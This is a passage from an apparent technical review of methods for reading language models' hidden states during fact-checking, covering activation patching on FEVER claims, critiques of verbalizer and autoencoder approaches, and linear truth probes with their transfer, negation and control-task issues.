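Here *h*ᵢˡ is the hidden state of the claim's *i*-th token at layer *l*. The weight *w*ᵢ is 1 for the last token of each noun and verb, and 0 for every other token. For "Charlemagne was crowned emperor on Christmas Day", the sum includes the last tokens of "Charlemagne", "crowned" and "emperor" but leaves out "on". The method uses last tokens because earlier research found that models gather information about a name at its last token.

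The facts depend heavily on which tokens are used. When Bronzini and colleagues added up the hidden states of every token in "Bojack Horseman's creator is also American", several layers produced facts about a different series, *Hannibal*, and its creator, Bryan Fuller.

The researchers repeat the second run with the sum from each layer. They draw every fact as two points joined by a labelled arrow, which gives a graph that changes from layer to layer. The method is activation patching, used to read hidden states rather than to test their effects. The researchers don't change anything in the first run, so the method can't show that a decoded fact influenced the verdict.

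### Charlemagne and George Lucas

For the Charlemagne claim, layer 3 yields facts about individual words. By layer 9, the facts are about Charlemagne and are correct. At layer 14, they are about Charles V, a Holy Roman emperor who lived about 700 years later. The layer 14 graph still connects Christmas Day with its date and with the emperor's coronation. Bronzini and colleagues count this as successful multi-hop reasoning, although the emperor is the wrong one.

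They describe this as a swap in the model's representation, but summing the hidden states could also have caused it. The second run receives one vector that blends "Charlemagne", "crowned" and "emperor", and an emperor called Charles is a reasonable guess at what it stands for. Patching in the state for "Charlemagne" alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

The other FEVER example is "George Lucas founded a visual effects company", which is true because Lucas founded Industrial Light & Magic. The facts translated from layer 9 include his founding of the company but list its acronym, ILM, as a separate entity. At layer 19, only "ILM" is described as a special effects company, and only the full name is connected to Lucas. In the first run's written answer, the company is a single entity again, but Lucas is no longer identified as its founder.

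Bronzini and colleagues attribute the model's error to the split. But the graph treats every distinct string as a distinct entity, so a company whose name is written two ways appears as two companies. Someone taking notes might well write a name two ways without being confused about who founded which company.

### Which layers produce usable facts

Bronzini and colleagues describe a broadly similar progression across claims:

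| Layers | Typical output of the second run |
| --- | --- |
| 1–3 | Word fragments and guesses at names, with valid facts in only 40% of runs |
| 4 | Facts about the subject's general context, with valid facts in 75% of runs |
| 5–21 | Facts about the subject, then facts closer to the claim |
| 27–32 | Unstructured text in over 90% of runs, often nonsense or statements about the Beatles |

Layers 22 to 26 are transitional, and the output for some claims breaks down earlier. These examples, paraphrased from the logical notation, show how much it varies:

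| Layer | "Empress Matilda moved to Germany as a child" | "Robin was murdered by the Joker in a 1989 book" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mexico is a country in North America | The Beatles formed in Liverpool |
| 5 | Mary Queen of Scots was a queen | The Joker is a villain |
| 10 | Matilda was born in England, a daughter of Henry I | Batman killed the Joker |
| 18 | Matilda moved to Germany | Robin is Dick Grayson |
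| 20 | Theodora lived in Byzantium | The Beatles were a rock band |
| 30 | A request for clarification | An introduction to a list of facts about the Beatles |

The Matilda column supports the idea that facts about the subject come before facts about the claim. The Robin column supports it less well, since layer 10 has the wrong killer and the wrong victim. Adding hidden states may contribute to this error, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its parts, so it preserves who killed whom only if the individual states encode it.

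Bronzini and colleagues looked for turning points by comparing the graphs of neighboring layers for over 500 mid-length FEVER claims. They matched each entity in one graph with the most similar entity in the other and averaged the similarities. They then used a clustering algorithm to group layers with similar amounts of change. This method shows only where the output changes, so the researchers read individual examples to judge what it was about.

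The late layers may still contain facts despite the breakdown there. Bronzini and colleagues speculate that retrieval is over by then and that the model's attention has moved to the examples in the prompt. A simpler explanation is that late-layer states may be in the wrong form for the method. It inserts every sum at the model's input, where the first layer normally receives a word's vector, whereas late layers prepare the prediction of the next token.

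The pattern also varies between models. For the Robin claim, Falcon 7B produced facts about the tennis player Rafael Nadal from layers 18 to 20 and facts about New York from roughly the next ten layers.

### A model that rejects most true claims

Bronzini and colleagues tested the first run's verdicts on 1,000 FEVER claims of moderate length, 726 SUPPORTED and 274 REFUTED. Llama was right on 58.1% of them, while always answering "true" would have scored 72.6%. The published recalls, 0.456 for SUPPORTED and 0.912 for REFUTED, give these counts:

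| Label | Llama answered "true" | Llama answered "false" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SUPPORTED | 331 | 395 |
| REFUTED | 24 | 250 |

The balanced accuracy is (0.456 + 0.912) / 2 = 0.684. *Unveiling LLMs* reports the same number as the ROC AUC (AUROC). The two are equal here because Llama gives only a verdict, with no finer score. A true claim therefore outranks a false one only if Llama accepts the true one and rejects the false one, and ties count half, so the AUROC is the average of the two recalls. A value of 0.684 means that Llama's verdicts contain some information about the labels, but the AUROC adds nothing to the balanced accuracy.

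Llama answered "false" 645 times, and 61% of those claims were SUPPORTED, so most of the graphs for rejected claims come from wrong verdicts. Bronzini and colleagues search one such graph, in their George Lucas example, for the faulty fact. But Llama rejects more than half of all true claims, so it might have rejected this one even if the graph had connected the company's name and founder. Blaming the split between them would require showing that such splits are more common before wrong verdicts than before right ones.

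Bronzini and colleagues suggest that refuting a claim may take less knowledge than confirming it. The prompt's appeal to "journalistic integrity" might also make Llama overcautious, but that can't be the whole explanation, because with the same prompt the recalls on 400 climate claims were nearly equal, at 0.704 for true claims and 0.722 for false ones.

The second run has a very different lean, towards "true". It also produces a verdict at each layer, which agreed with the first run's answer in 54% of layers when that answer was "true" but only 14% when it was "false". The same figures would result if, regardless of the first run's answer, the second run answered "true" 54% of the time, "false" 14% of the time, and otherwise gave no valid verdict. Two of the three examples in its prompt are true, which may encourage this lean.

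A graph for a rejected claim therefore comes mostly from runs in which Llama accepted the claim or gave no verdict, so it is a poor explanation of why Llama rejected the claim.

### No answer key for the decoded facts

Nobody knows which facts a hidden state holds, so there is no correct answer to check the translation against. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge this and judge only whether the translated facts are relevant to the claim.

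Checking whether the decoded facts are true isn't a good test either. For the Matilda claim, layer 16 gives Germany as her place of death and layer 17 gives England, but she died in Rouen, in Normandy. The output doesn't show whether the model learned the wrong place, the sum distorted what it learned, or the second run guessed.

The decoded facts can also differ for the same claim at the same layer. *Unveiling LLMs* prints two sets of results for the Bojack Horseman claim, both described as using its standard choice of tokens. At layer 8, the creator is correctly decoded as Raphael Bob-Waksberg, slightly misspelled, in one set and as Ryan Murphy in the other. Either some setting differed or the output varies between runs. Repeating each run a few times would show how much of the change between layers is noise.

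Kimura and Ozaki, in *Analysis of LLM Reasoning Processes for Logical Tasks using Latent-Explorer*, had this problem when they applied the method to logic puzzles. They found that the decoded facts kept changing more in later layers when the model's answer was wrong, which could serve as a warning sign. But on one dataset, the model got 90% of 30 puzzles right, so only three answers were wrong. Kimura and Ozaki say they still need a way to separate changes in reasoning from noise.

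The Beatles appear only in the second prompt, so the statements about them come from the second run and not from the claim's hidden states. Bronzini and colleagues suspect that text leaks from the second prompt when the patched vector contains little factual knowledge. Changing the examples in that prompt would identify leaked text, because that text would change too.

Knowledge that the second run adds is harder to recognize than a leak, because it can look like a perfect translation. Suppose the vector from layer 9 contains only "George Lucas" and "company". Llama has learned that Lucas founded Industrial Light & Magic, and the second run passes the vector through all 32 layers, so it could retrieve that fact itself. Its output would then show that Llama has learned the fact, but not that the first run had retrieved it by layer 9.

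The differences between layers are still informative because the second prompt stays the same, so any change in the output, apart from noise, must come from the patched vector. For the three claims printed in full, vectors from before the first layer produced no usable facts, while those from the middle layers usually identified the subject. The early layers must therefore add something that helps Llama recognize who or what the claim is about. The evidence that they retrieve further facts is much weaker.

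### Does the translation add anything to the text?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this more generally. They call the model under study the target and the model that describes its hidden states the verbalizer. Information is privileged if it can be obtained from the target's internal states but not by reading the target's input or prompting it.

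Patchscopes, the 2024 framework that Bronzini and colleagues built on, patches a single token's state into an untrained verbalizer. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the states of all the tokens at one layer. On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT scored 64% and Patchscopes 38%. Llama 3.1 8B also scored 64% when it simply read the text.

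The hidden states thus gave the verbalizer no advantage over the text on these questions. Li and colleagues also trained models to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states. A model that answered from the reconstruction did about as well as LIT on most question types, so a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the input and then answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, they invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained one model or both on these facts. The table averages the published scores over six types of question:

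| Target trained on the people | Verbalizer trained on the people | Patchscopes | LIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 35% | 24% |
| No | Yes | 37% | 27% |

In the last row, the target has learned no facts about these people, yet the verbalizer does about as well as when the target has learned them. Chance probably explains some of this, because the last two rows used a version with at most ten possible answers per question type, and Patchscopes is counted as correct if any of its many outputs contains the right answer. But chance can't easily explain a LIT score of 45% for favorite foods. The verbalizer evidently responds to the name with facts from its own training.

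This matters slightly differently for *Unveiling LLMs*, where both runs use the same model. If the second run can supply the name of Industrial Light & Magic's founder, the model being studied has learned it. The graph can therefore reveal facts that Llama has learned, but it is weak evidence about whether the first run retrieves them, or when.

A useful control would put the claim's nouns and verbs into the second prompt as ordinary text, without the patched vector. If Llama writes the same facts about George Lucas, the vector added nothing that the words didn't provide. A second control would patch in a state for "George Lucas" from an unrelated sentence. The facts of interest are those that appear only with the state from the FEVER claim.

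### When prior knowledge overrides the hidden state

The second run's output can also contradict the state it is supposed to translate. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences such as "Here is a purple broccoli" and patched the state for "broccoli" into a question about its color. The models often answered "green", the usual color of broccoli. With examples in the second prompt, Llama 2 7B, the model that Bronzini and colleagues studied, gave the color from the sentence only 5.42% of the time.

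FEVER's false claims create the same conflict. When Llama reads "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books", a second run that translates its hidden state might yield "American" because Llama retrieved the correct fact to check the claim. It might also yield "American" because that word usually goes with Rogue and the translation lost the state's information about "Canadian". The decoded fact would be the same whether the check succeeded or the translation failed.

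Gong and colleagues propose a correction called BALOR. It asks the question twice, once with the patched state and once with the ordinary word "broccoli" in its place. The second version shows what the model would answer without the sentence about purple broccoli. For each possible next token, BALOR combines the model's two scores:

corrected score = (1 + α) × patched score − α × ordinary score

Suppose "green" scores 3 points higher than "purple" with the ordinary word, but only 1 point higher with the patched state. With α = 1, the corrected gap is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so "purple" now scores higher. The patched state shifted the gap 2 points towards "purple", which was too little to change the answer, and the correction doubles that shift.

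BALOR raised Llama 2 7B's score with examples from 5.42% to 52.10%, which still leaves nearly half the answers wrong. It also amplifies any other difference between the patched state and the ordinary word, including noise. The right answer was known in *Faithful-Patchscopes* because the experimenters chose the color, but nobody knows what the state for a FEVER claim should yield.

### Trained translators

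Newer methods train a model to do the translating. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models on a range of tasks to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, used one model to reconstruct the original text from a hidden state and another to answer questions from that reconstruction alone. A reader can check the reconstruction to see whether a wrong answer came from an error there.

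Zhao and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Patchscopes scored 0.027 out of 1, Activation Oracles 0.423, and their own method 0.608 to 0.624, depending on which model did the reconstruction. The Patchscopes score isn't an estimate for Bronzini and colleagues' method, because that method sums several states and gives examples to the second run. About a third of the outputs from Zhao and colleagues' best models were highly repetitive.

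These scores measure how much of the original text a method recovers. That is useful when the text is unknown, but a FEVER researcher already has the claim. Recovering "George Lucas founded a visual effects company" perfectly wouldn't show whether the model had retrieved Industrial Light & Magic.

*Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *Unveiling LLMs*, moves away from patching. It represents each of 2,996 concepts by a random list of 4,096 values, each 1 or −1. It links Mexico and peso by multiplying their lists entry by entry, and represents several links by adding such products. A trained network converts hidden states into this form. Multiplying the result by Mexico's list cancels that list and leaves something close to peso's list.

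The method doesn't use a second language model run to write the answer, so nothing can leak from that run's prompt. But it can find only concepts on its list, and the network might itself learn that Mexico goes with peso. The main test doesn't rule this out, because it used the same word pairs as the training examples in a new sentence pattern.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces another approach, the natural language autoencoder. One model describes a hidden state in words, and a second tries to rebuild the state from the description. The closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the better the description scores.

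Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify a state without being correct. If the first model always described the Charlemagne state as "Charles V at Christmas", the second could learn which state that phrase stands for and rebuild it perfectly. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training makes the descriptions better at predicting a model's behavior but also adds unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method keeps the improvement in prediction and limits the unsupported details.

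In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give the best reply so far to Li and colleagues. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or a writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its hidden states than with the text itself. The descriptions must therefore contain information that Qwen doesn't infer from the text when asked directly.

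That is more than Li and colleagues found for the older methods, but the result doesn't show where the information comes from. The model that writes the descriptions is a specially trained copy of Qwen3-8B, and some of the conclusions may come from it rather than from the hidden states. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty in its experiments, where the two models also start from the same base model and share its prior knowledge.

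Bazzani and Mossing also found that averaging hidden states over more tokens made it harder to recover a secret word, which was mainly readable at one point in the text. But averaging made invented information easier to detect, as long as the average stayed within the invented passage. A sum like the one in *Unveiling LLMs* may similarly obscure a fact that is present at only one token of a claim.

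An accurate description of a hidden state may not explain the model's verdict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that read hidden states help predict how an edit to the prompt will change a model's behavior. None improved on a predictor given only the transcript. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the concept and the behavior, but seldom linked them as cause and effect.

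For the George Lucas claim, showing that connection would require an intervention in the first run. A researcher could take the layer 19 states from a prompt in which Llama accepts a paraphrase of the claim, insert them at the matching tokens, and see whether the verdict changes to "true". If it did, that would show that those states affect the verdict, but the researcher would need further tests to show that the company's split name was the reason.

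## Linear probes for truth and how they carry over to FEVER claims

A linear probe uses a model's hidden state to give each claim a single score for how likely it is to be true. This is much less information than a translation of the hidden state into words provides. Researchers can score thousands of claims in minutes, and much of the debate over whether models represent truth relies on these scores.

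### Two ways to find a direction

Both standard probes score a hidden state *h* with a weighted sum of its numbers, θ · *h*. They differ in how the weights θ are chosen.

Logistic regression converts the sum into a probability that the claim is true:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ · *h* + *b*))

It then searches for the θ and *b* that make this loss as small as possible over the training claims:

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

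Here *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The loss is small when true claims get high probabilities and false claims get low ones.

The second method needs no search. It subtracts the average hidden state of the false claims, μ⁻, from that of the true claims, μ⁺:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use mass-mean probing, which scores a statement by projecting its hidden state onto the direction from the average hidden state of false statements to that of true ones. The researcher first subtracts the overall average from every hidden state, then counts a positive score as "true".

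The two methods can disagree even on tidy data. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers instead of 4,096. True claims start at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). Each claim is then shifted diagonally, by (2, 2) if its subject is famous and by (−2, −2) if its subject is obscure.

| Claim | Hidden state | Mass-mean score | Logistic regression score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, obscure subject | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
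| True, average subject | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| True, famous subject | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| False, obscure subject | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |
| False, average subject | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| False, famous subject | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |

The difference of the means is (2, 0), the direction in which truth moves a state. It misclassifies two of the six claims because fame also moves states along that axis. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which is unaffected by fame and classifies all six correctly. But (1, −1) equals (2, 0) minus (1, 1), so moving a state in that direction makes the claim true and also makes its subject more obscure.

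For new claims that resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct the mass-mean score to θ · Σ⁻¹*h*, where Σ is a matrix describing how states vary within each class. Adding a little noise to the example gives Σ an inverse, and the corrected probe then has nearly the same boundary as logistic regression.

The choice of direction matters most when a researcher uses it to change a model's answer. Marks and Tegmark trained mass-mean and logistic regression probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to Llama 2's hidden states while the model judged false statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it called true ones true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. This advantage almost disappeared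 in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

### A probe trained on FEVER

On FEVER, Aiersilan's logistic regression probe, trained on 280 claims, reached an AUROC of 0.955 for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 17 of 32. The same method reached 0.960 for Mistral-7B (layer 14 of 32) and 0.921 for Qwen2.5-7B (layer 20 of 28). Small neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries, came within 0.006 of these scores, so the separation between the labels is close to linear.

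With 80 test claims, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.024, so these results are too imprecise to rank the three models. Aiersilan reports scores from the highest-scoring layer, apparently chosen on the same test claims, which makes the scores slightly too high.

The other detectors in the study did far worse on FEVER. Some of them have a model write several continuations and measure how much they vary, and these had AUROCs between 0.425 and 0.527. But the model wrote the continuations without seeing the answer being tested, so the comparison strongly favors probes, as Aiersilan acknowledges.

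Aiersilan trained and tested each probe on the same dataset and names transfer between datasets as a next step.

### Control tasks

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels for 280 claims, because a flat boundary can separate points however they are labeled if there are no more points than dimensions plus one and the points don't line up in some special way. A perfect score on the training claims is therefore not evidence that the model represents truth.

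Held-out claims are a better test, but a probe can do well on them by memorizing something they share with the training claims. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. In their tasks, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The labels have no meaning, so a probe can succeed only by learning which word got which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

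To build a control task from FEVER, a researcher could toss a coin for each subject and give every claim about that subject the same label. If India gets "true", every claim about India is labeled true, including the false ones. The researcher then trains the probe on some claims about each subject and tests it on others. Suppose the probe scores 86% on the real labels and 80% on the control labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is only 6 points, so it could have reached most of its real accuracy by recognizing subjects. A control score of 55% would make that explanation much weaker.

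This control differs from shuffling labels among individual claims, which leaves nothing for the probe to learn. It requires a split in which training and test claims share source pages, because FEVER's official sets never do. The official separation already prevents much of the memorization that the control measures, so the control is most useful for studies that split their own sample at random.

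### From one dataset to another

If a probe has found a general representation of truth, it should work on unfamiliar data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with 49 datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. FEVER isn't among them. The most similar datasets are CounterFact, CREAK and SAPLMA, three collections of single statements whose topics include people, places, companies and animals.

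Liu and colleagues first trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. They tested these probes on eight other datasets covering short answers, summaries and sentence completion. They then trained new probes on the 41 remaining datasets and tested them on the same eight. The figures below are for Llama 2 7B, and guessing would score 50%.

| Method | TruthfulQA only, tested on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA only, tested on the eight | 41 datasets, tested on the eight |
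| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 82.28% | 54.44% | 69.24% |
| Mass-mean | 77.08% | 50.71% | 70.47% |
| Asking the model | 62.96% | 63.31% | 64.76% |

The probes trained on TruthfulQA had evidently learned something specific to it. Adding more datasets helped much more than adding more examples from each, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The mass-mean probe did even better on Mistral 7B, at 77.11%.

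Liu and colleagues take this as a positive sign that a universal boundary between truth and falsehood exists. But a probe could get some of that 70% accuracy by recognizing GPT-4's style, because GPT-4 wrote the false answers or summaries for four of the eight test datasets and for several training datasets. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on data that included one set of news summaries, it told true from false in that set 99.38% of the time, which is suspiciously high for spotting factual errors. Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because the mass-mean probe also scored 82.60% on SciQ, a set of science questions whose wrong answers came with the dataset.

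The 70% figure doesn't predict performance on FEVER either, because none of the eight test datasets consists of single statements. The training mix did include them.

### Uniform statements against varied ones

Marks and Tegmark instead made each dataset as uniform as possible. One set follows the pattern "The city of [city] is in [country]", another gives the meanings of Spanish words, and a third compares numbers. Other sets negate these statements or join two of them with "and" or "or". They chose facts that the models were very likely to know, so a probe's failure is probably not due to the model's ignorance or an ambiguous sentence.

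The sets differ greatly, so transfer between them is a demanding test. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations.

The uniform sets also help separate truth from probability. For plain statements about cities, truth correlates strongly (0.85) with the probability the model assigns to the text. For negated statements, the correlation is −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained another probe on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. This probe did worse than chance on sets where false statements are more probable than true ones. The truth probes must therefore respond to more than the probability of the text.

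FEVER offers little of this control. If a probe misclassifies "Rick Yune was on a series that cancelled on December 12", the model may not know the fact, the label may be questionable, or the probe may be bad. A correct classification is just as hard to interpret when a claim's wording predicts its label, because the probe may be relying on the wording rather than on whether the claim is true.

FEVER makes it much harder for a probe to succeed by learning a single relation. A probe that works on cities may have learned which cities go with which countries, and this won't help with who directed a film or whether an album came out in 2011. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* describes scores on uniform datasets as saturated and suggests that researchers may have designed their methods around them.

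A sensible compromise is to train the probe on the uniform sets and test it on FEVER. Half the negated statements in those sets are true, so the probe can't learn from them that "not" signals a false claim. It is better to keep each claim's full stop and use the hidden state there, because when Marks and Tegmark used the last word instead, statements sometimes grouped by that word, for example all those ending in "China".

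### Negated claims

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show how much this transfer depends on the layer. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

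A model of hidden states from earlier work by Bürger and colleagues explains how a probe can invert instead of merely failing. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the hidden state is:

*h* = τ*g* + τ*s**k*

The direction *g* separates true from false regardless of negation, while *k* reverses when the statement is negated. For affirmative statements, truth moves the state along *g* + *k*, so that is the direction the probe learns. For negated statements, truth moves it along *g* − *k*. If *g* and *k* are at right angles, a true negated statement scores

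(*g* − *k*) · (*g* + *k*) = |*g*|² − |*k*|²

This is negative whenever *k* is longer than *g*, and the probe then gets negated statements backwards. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, *k* explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and *g* about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and in later layers *g* dominated. The early layers may represent something like whether Paris and France belong together, which matches truth only when the sentence has no "not".

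On FEVER, a probe that inverts on negated claims would rate "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" as true. A probe trained on FEVER would probably rate it as false, but perhaps only because it contains "not". If so, the probe would also rate the true statement "Magic Johnson did not play for the Celtics" as false. Only about 4% of claims in a balanced sample contain "not", so getting all of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most about 4 points. Errors on phrases such as "failed to" would lower it further, but researchers still need to score negated claims separately to detect either fault.

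For the same Llama model, Aiersilan's best layer is 17, well past the inverted layers. This makes the choice of layer slightly less of a concern, but the probe could still be using the word "not" as a shortcut.

Poulis and colleagues found that putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. A probe trained on bare FEVER claims may therefore not work on the same claims inside a fact-checking prompt.

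Probes also transferred poorly to statements that required more counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities, although a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. "India borders 6 countries" may involve a similar count, unless the model has learned the number. Poulis and colleagues note that their harder statements are also longer, so length may also have contributed to the drop.

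### Changing the form of a statement

When a probe fails on altered statements, it may have learned the wrong direction, or the model's states may no longer separate true from false. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility separately by training a new probe for each alteration. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated statements into French and Spanish, and negated them.

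They measured how unusual the altered text was to the model by its perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens, this is:

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the *i*-th token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4.

Linear and nonlinear probes of Llama-3.1-8B both separated simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the statements were altered. The separation weakened as typos, punctuation and odd word order raised the statements' perplexity. Translating the statements also weakened it, even though their perplexity didn't rise. A larger model didn't necessarily help, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama showed the steepest decline of all with the nonlinear probe.

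Negation did not reduce the nonlinear probe's performance, which fits well with the results of Poulis and colleagues. True and false negated statements can still be separated using the hidden states, even where a probe trained only on affirmative statements labels the true ones false and the false ones true.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to their training data. Their experiments don't fully support this, because typos and machine translation can change a claim's meaning as well as its wording. A typo that turns "Rogue" into "Rouge" can remove the information needed to identify the subject, and a translation can be wrong. They didn't test natural paraphrases, which they say are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

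FEVER's handwritten paraphrases could help explain the decline, once someone has found them and matched them with their originals. If separation remained strong on the paraphrases, that would suggest that damaged text caused most of the decline, rather than the new wording itself.

### Neither true nor false

All these probes sort statements into two classes. In June 2025, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argued in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that this leaves out statements that are neither true nor false given what the model learned. An example is a statement that places an invented town in an invented country, since nothing the model learned could show whether it is true. Their proposed probe has three classes and uses the hidden states of all the tokens instead of only the last.

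FEVER's third label looks like a ready-made supply of such statements, but NEI describes what Wikipedia's text settles, while "neither" describes the model. The two can come apart in both directions:

| Claim | FEVER label | What a model might have learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Tilda Swinton is a vegan" | NEI | That it is true, from an interview |
| "David Schwimmer watched Big Nothing" | NEI | That Schwimmer starred in it, so it is very probably true |
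| "Shakira is Canadian" | NEI | That Shakira is Colombian, so it is probably false |
| A correct detail about a minor character in an old series | SUPPORTED | Nothing |

A probe trained on FEVER's three labels might separate NotEnoughInfo (NEI) claims quite well without detecting any gap in the model's knowledge. It could use topics that encyclopedias rarely cover, such as people's diets or viewing habits, or names and phrases that are common in NEI claims.

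A researcher would have to define a "neither" class in FEVER by the model's behavior. One option is to ask the question behind each claim in several wordings and put the claim in this class if the model's answers conflict or it answers that it doesn't know. The class would include claims labeled SUPPORTED, REFUTED and NEI. Removing these claims from the data for a two-class probe would also improve that probe, because no direction in the hidden states can separate true from false claims about facts the model never learned, except through wording or luck. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their own data may also not match what the model knows.

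### Claims chosen by fact-checkers

Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Fact-Checking*, tested a related method on AVeriTeC and two other collections of fact-checkers' claims, LIAR and FACTors. They made two copies of each training claim, one followed by the answer "true" and the other by "false". The average difference between the two copies' hidden states gave what they call a falsehood direction. They then projected the hidden state of each claim, without an added answer, onto this direction and trained a small classifier on these projections.

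Across eleven models with up to 12 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 62% on AVeriTeC, compared with 67% and 72% on the other two datasets. Compared with asking the models directly, without examples, accuracy improved by about 4 points on AVeriTeC and by 11 and 18 points on the others. A direction taken from AVeriTeC also transferred worse, and accuracy on FACTors fell by up to 20%.

Barcelos and colleagues attribute the weak result mainly to AVeriTeC's labels, which depend on web evidence that isn't in the claim's text. They add that AVeriTeC has more refuted claims and varies more in topic and length.

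It is doubtful that outside evidence explains the difference between the datasets, because all three have labels based on it. LIAR's labels come from PolitiFact, whose journalists research a claim before rating it, and FACTors draws on fact-checking reports. The mix of labels may matter more. If the AVeriTeC test claims had that dataset's usual mix, always answering "refuted" would have scored at least 66%, more than the method's average. Each test also used only 100 claims, so chance could explain some of the difference.

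A probe's accuracy should depend on whether the model has learned the fact, regardless of how annotators checked it. If so, FEVER should be easier for probes than AVeriTeC, even though FEVER's labels also depend on evidence.

### INTRA and the comparison of 18 methods

The March 2026 paper *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* tests transfer more broadly, comparing 18 methods on nine datasets, including AVeriTeC but not FEVER. All the supervised methods except one ready-made detector were trained on PopQA claims about little-known subjects, so the other eight datasets test how well those methods transfer.

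The paper also introduces a method called INTRA, which combines information from many tokens and layers in three steps. At each layer *l*, it first forms a weighted average of the hidden states *h*ₗᵢ of all the claim's tokens:

*h*ₗ = Σᵢ αₗᵢ *h*ₗᵢ, with αₗᵢ = exp(θ · *h*ₗᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θ · *h*ₗⱼ)

The weights α add up to 1, and training adjusts θ so that more useful tokens count for more. A linear probe then converts *h*ₗ into a probability *p*ₗ that the claim is true. Finally, INTRA combines the probabilities from the middle layers, such as layers 11 to 22 of Llama-3.1-8B:

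score = Σₗ βₗ *q*(*p*ₗ) + *b*

The function *q* puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale, and a regression on separate training claims sets the weights βₗ.

The table gives average AUROCs over the nine datasets, multiplied by 100, for INTRA and four of the simpler methods.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTRA | 77.7 | 72.8 | 69.5 | 73.3 |
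| Asking the model to assess the claim | 74.7 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Probability of the claim's text | 70.9 | 69.0 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| Linear probe on one middle layer | 70.2 | 68.4 | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| Mass-mean probe | 71.4 | 58.7 | 73.3 | 67.8 |

INTRA has the best average, but it beats asking the model, which takes more computing time, by only 1.3 points. On Phi-4-mini, the much simpler mass-mean probe beats INTRA by nearly 4 points. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that mass-mean probing does poorly on everything except the dataset it was introduced with.

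The single-layer linear probe is the closest to what most FEVER studies would use, and on average it did no better than ranking claims by how probable their text is. The probe may still measure more than probability, since two methods can reach the same score by getting different claims right. But a FEVER study should report the probability baseline, which takes very little compute, next to its probe.

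### Whether a general truth direction exists

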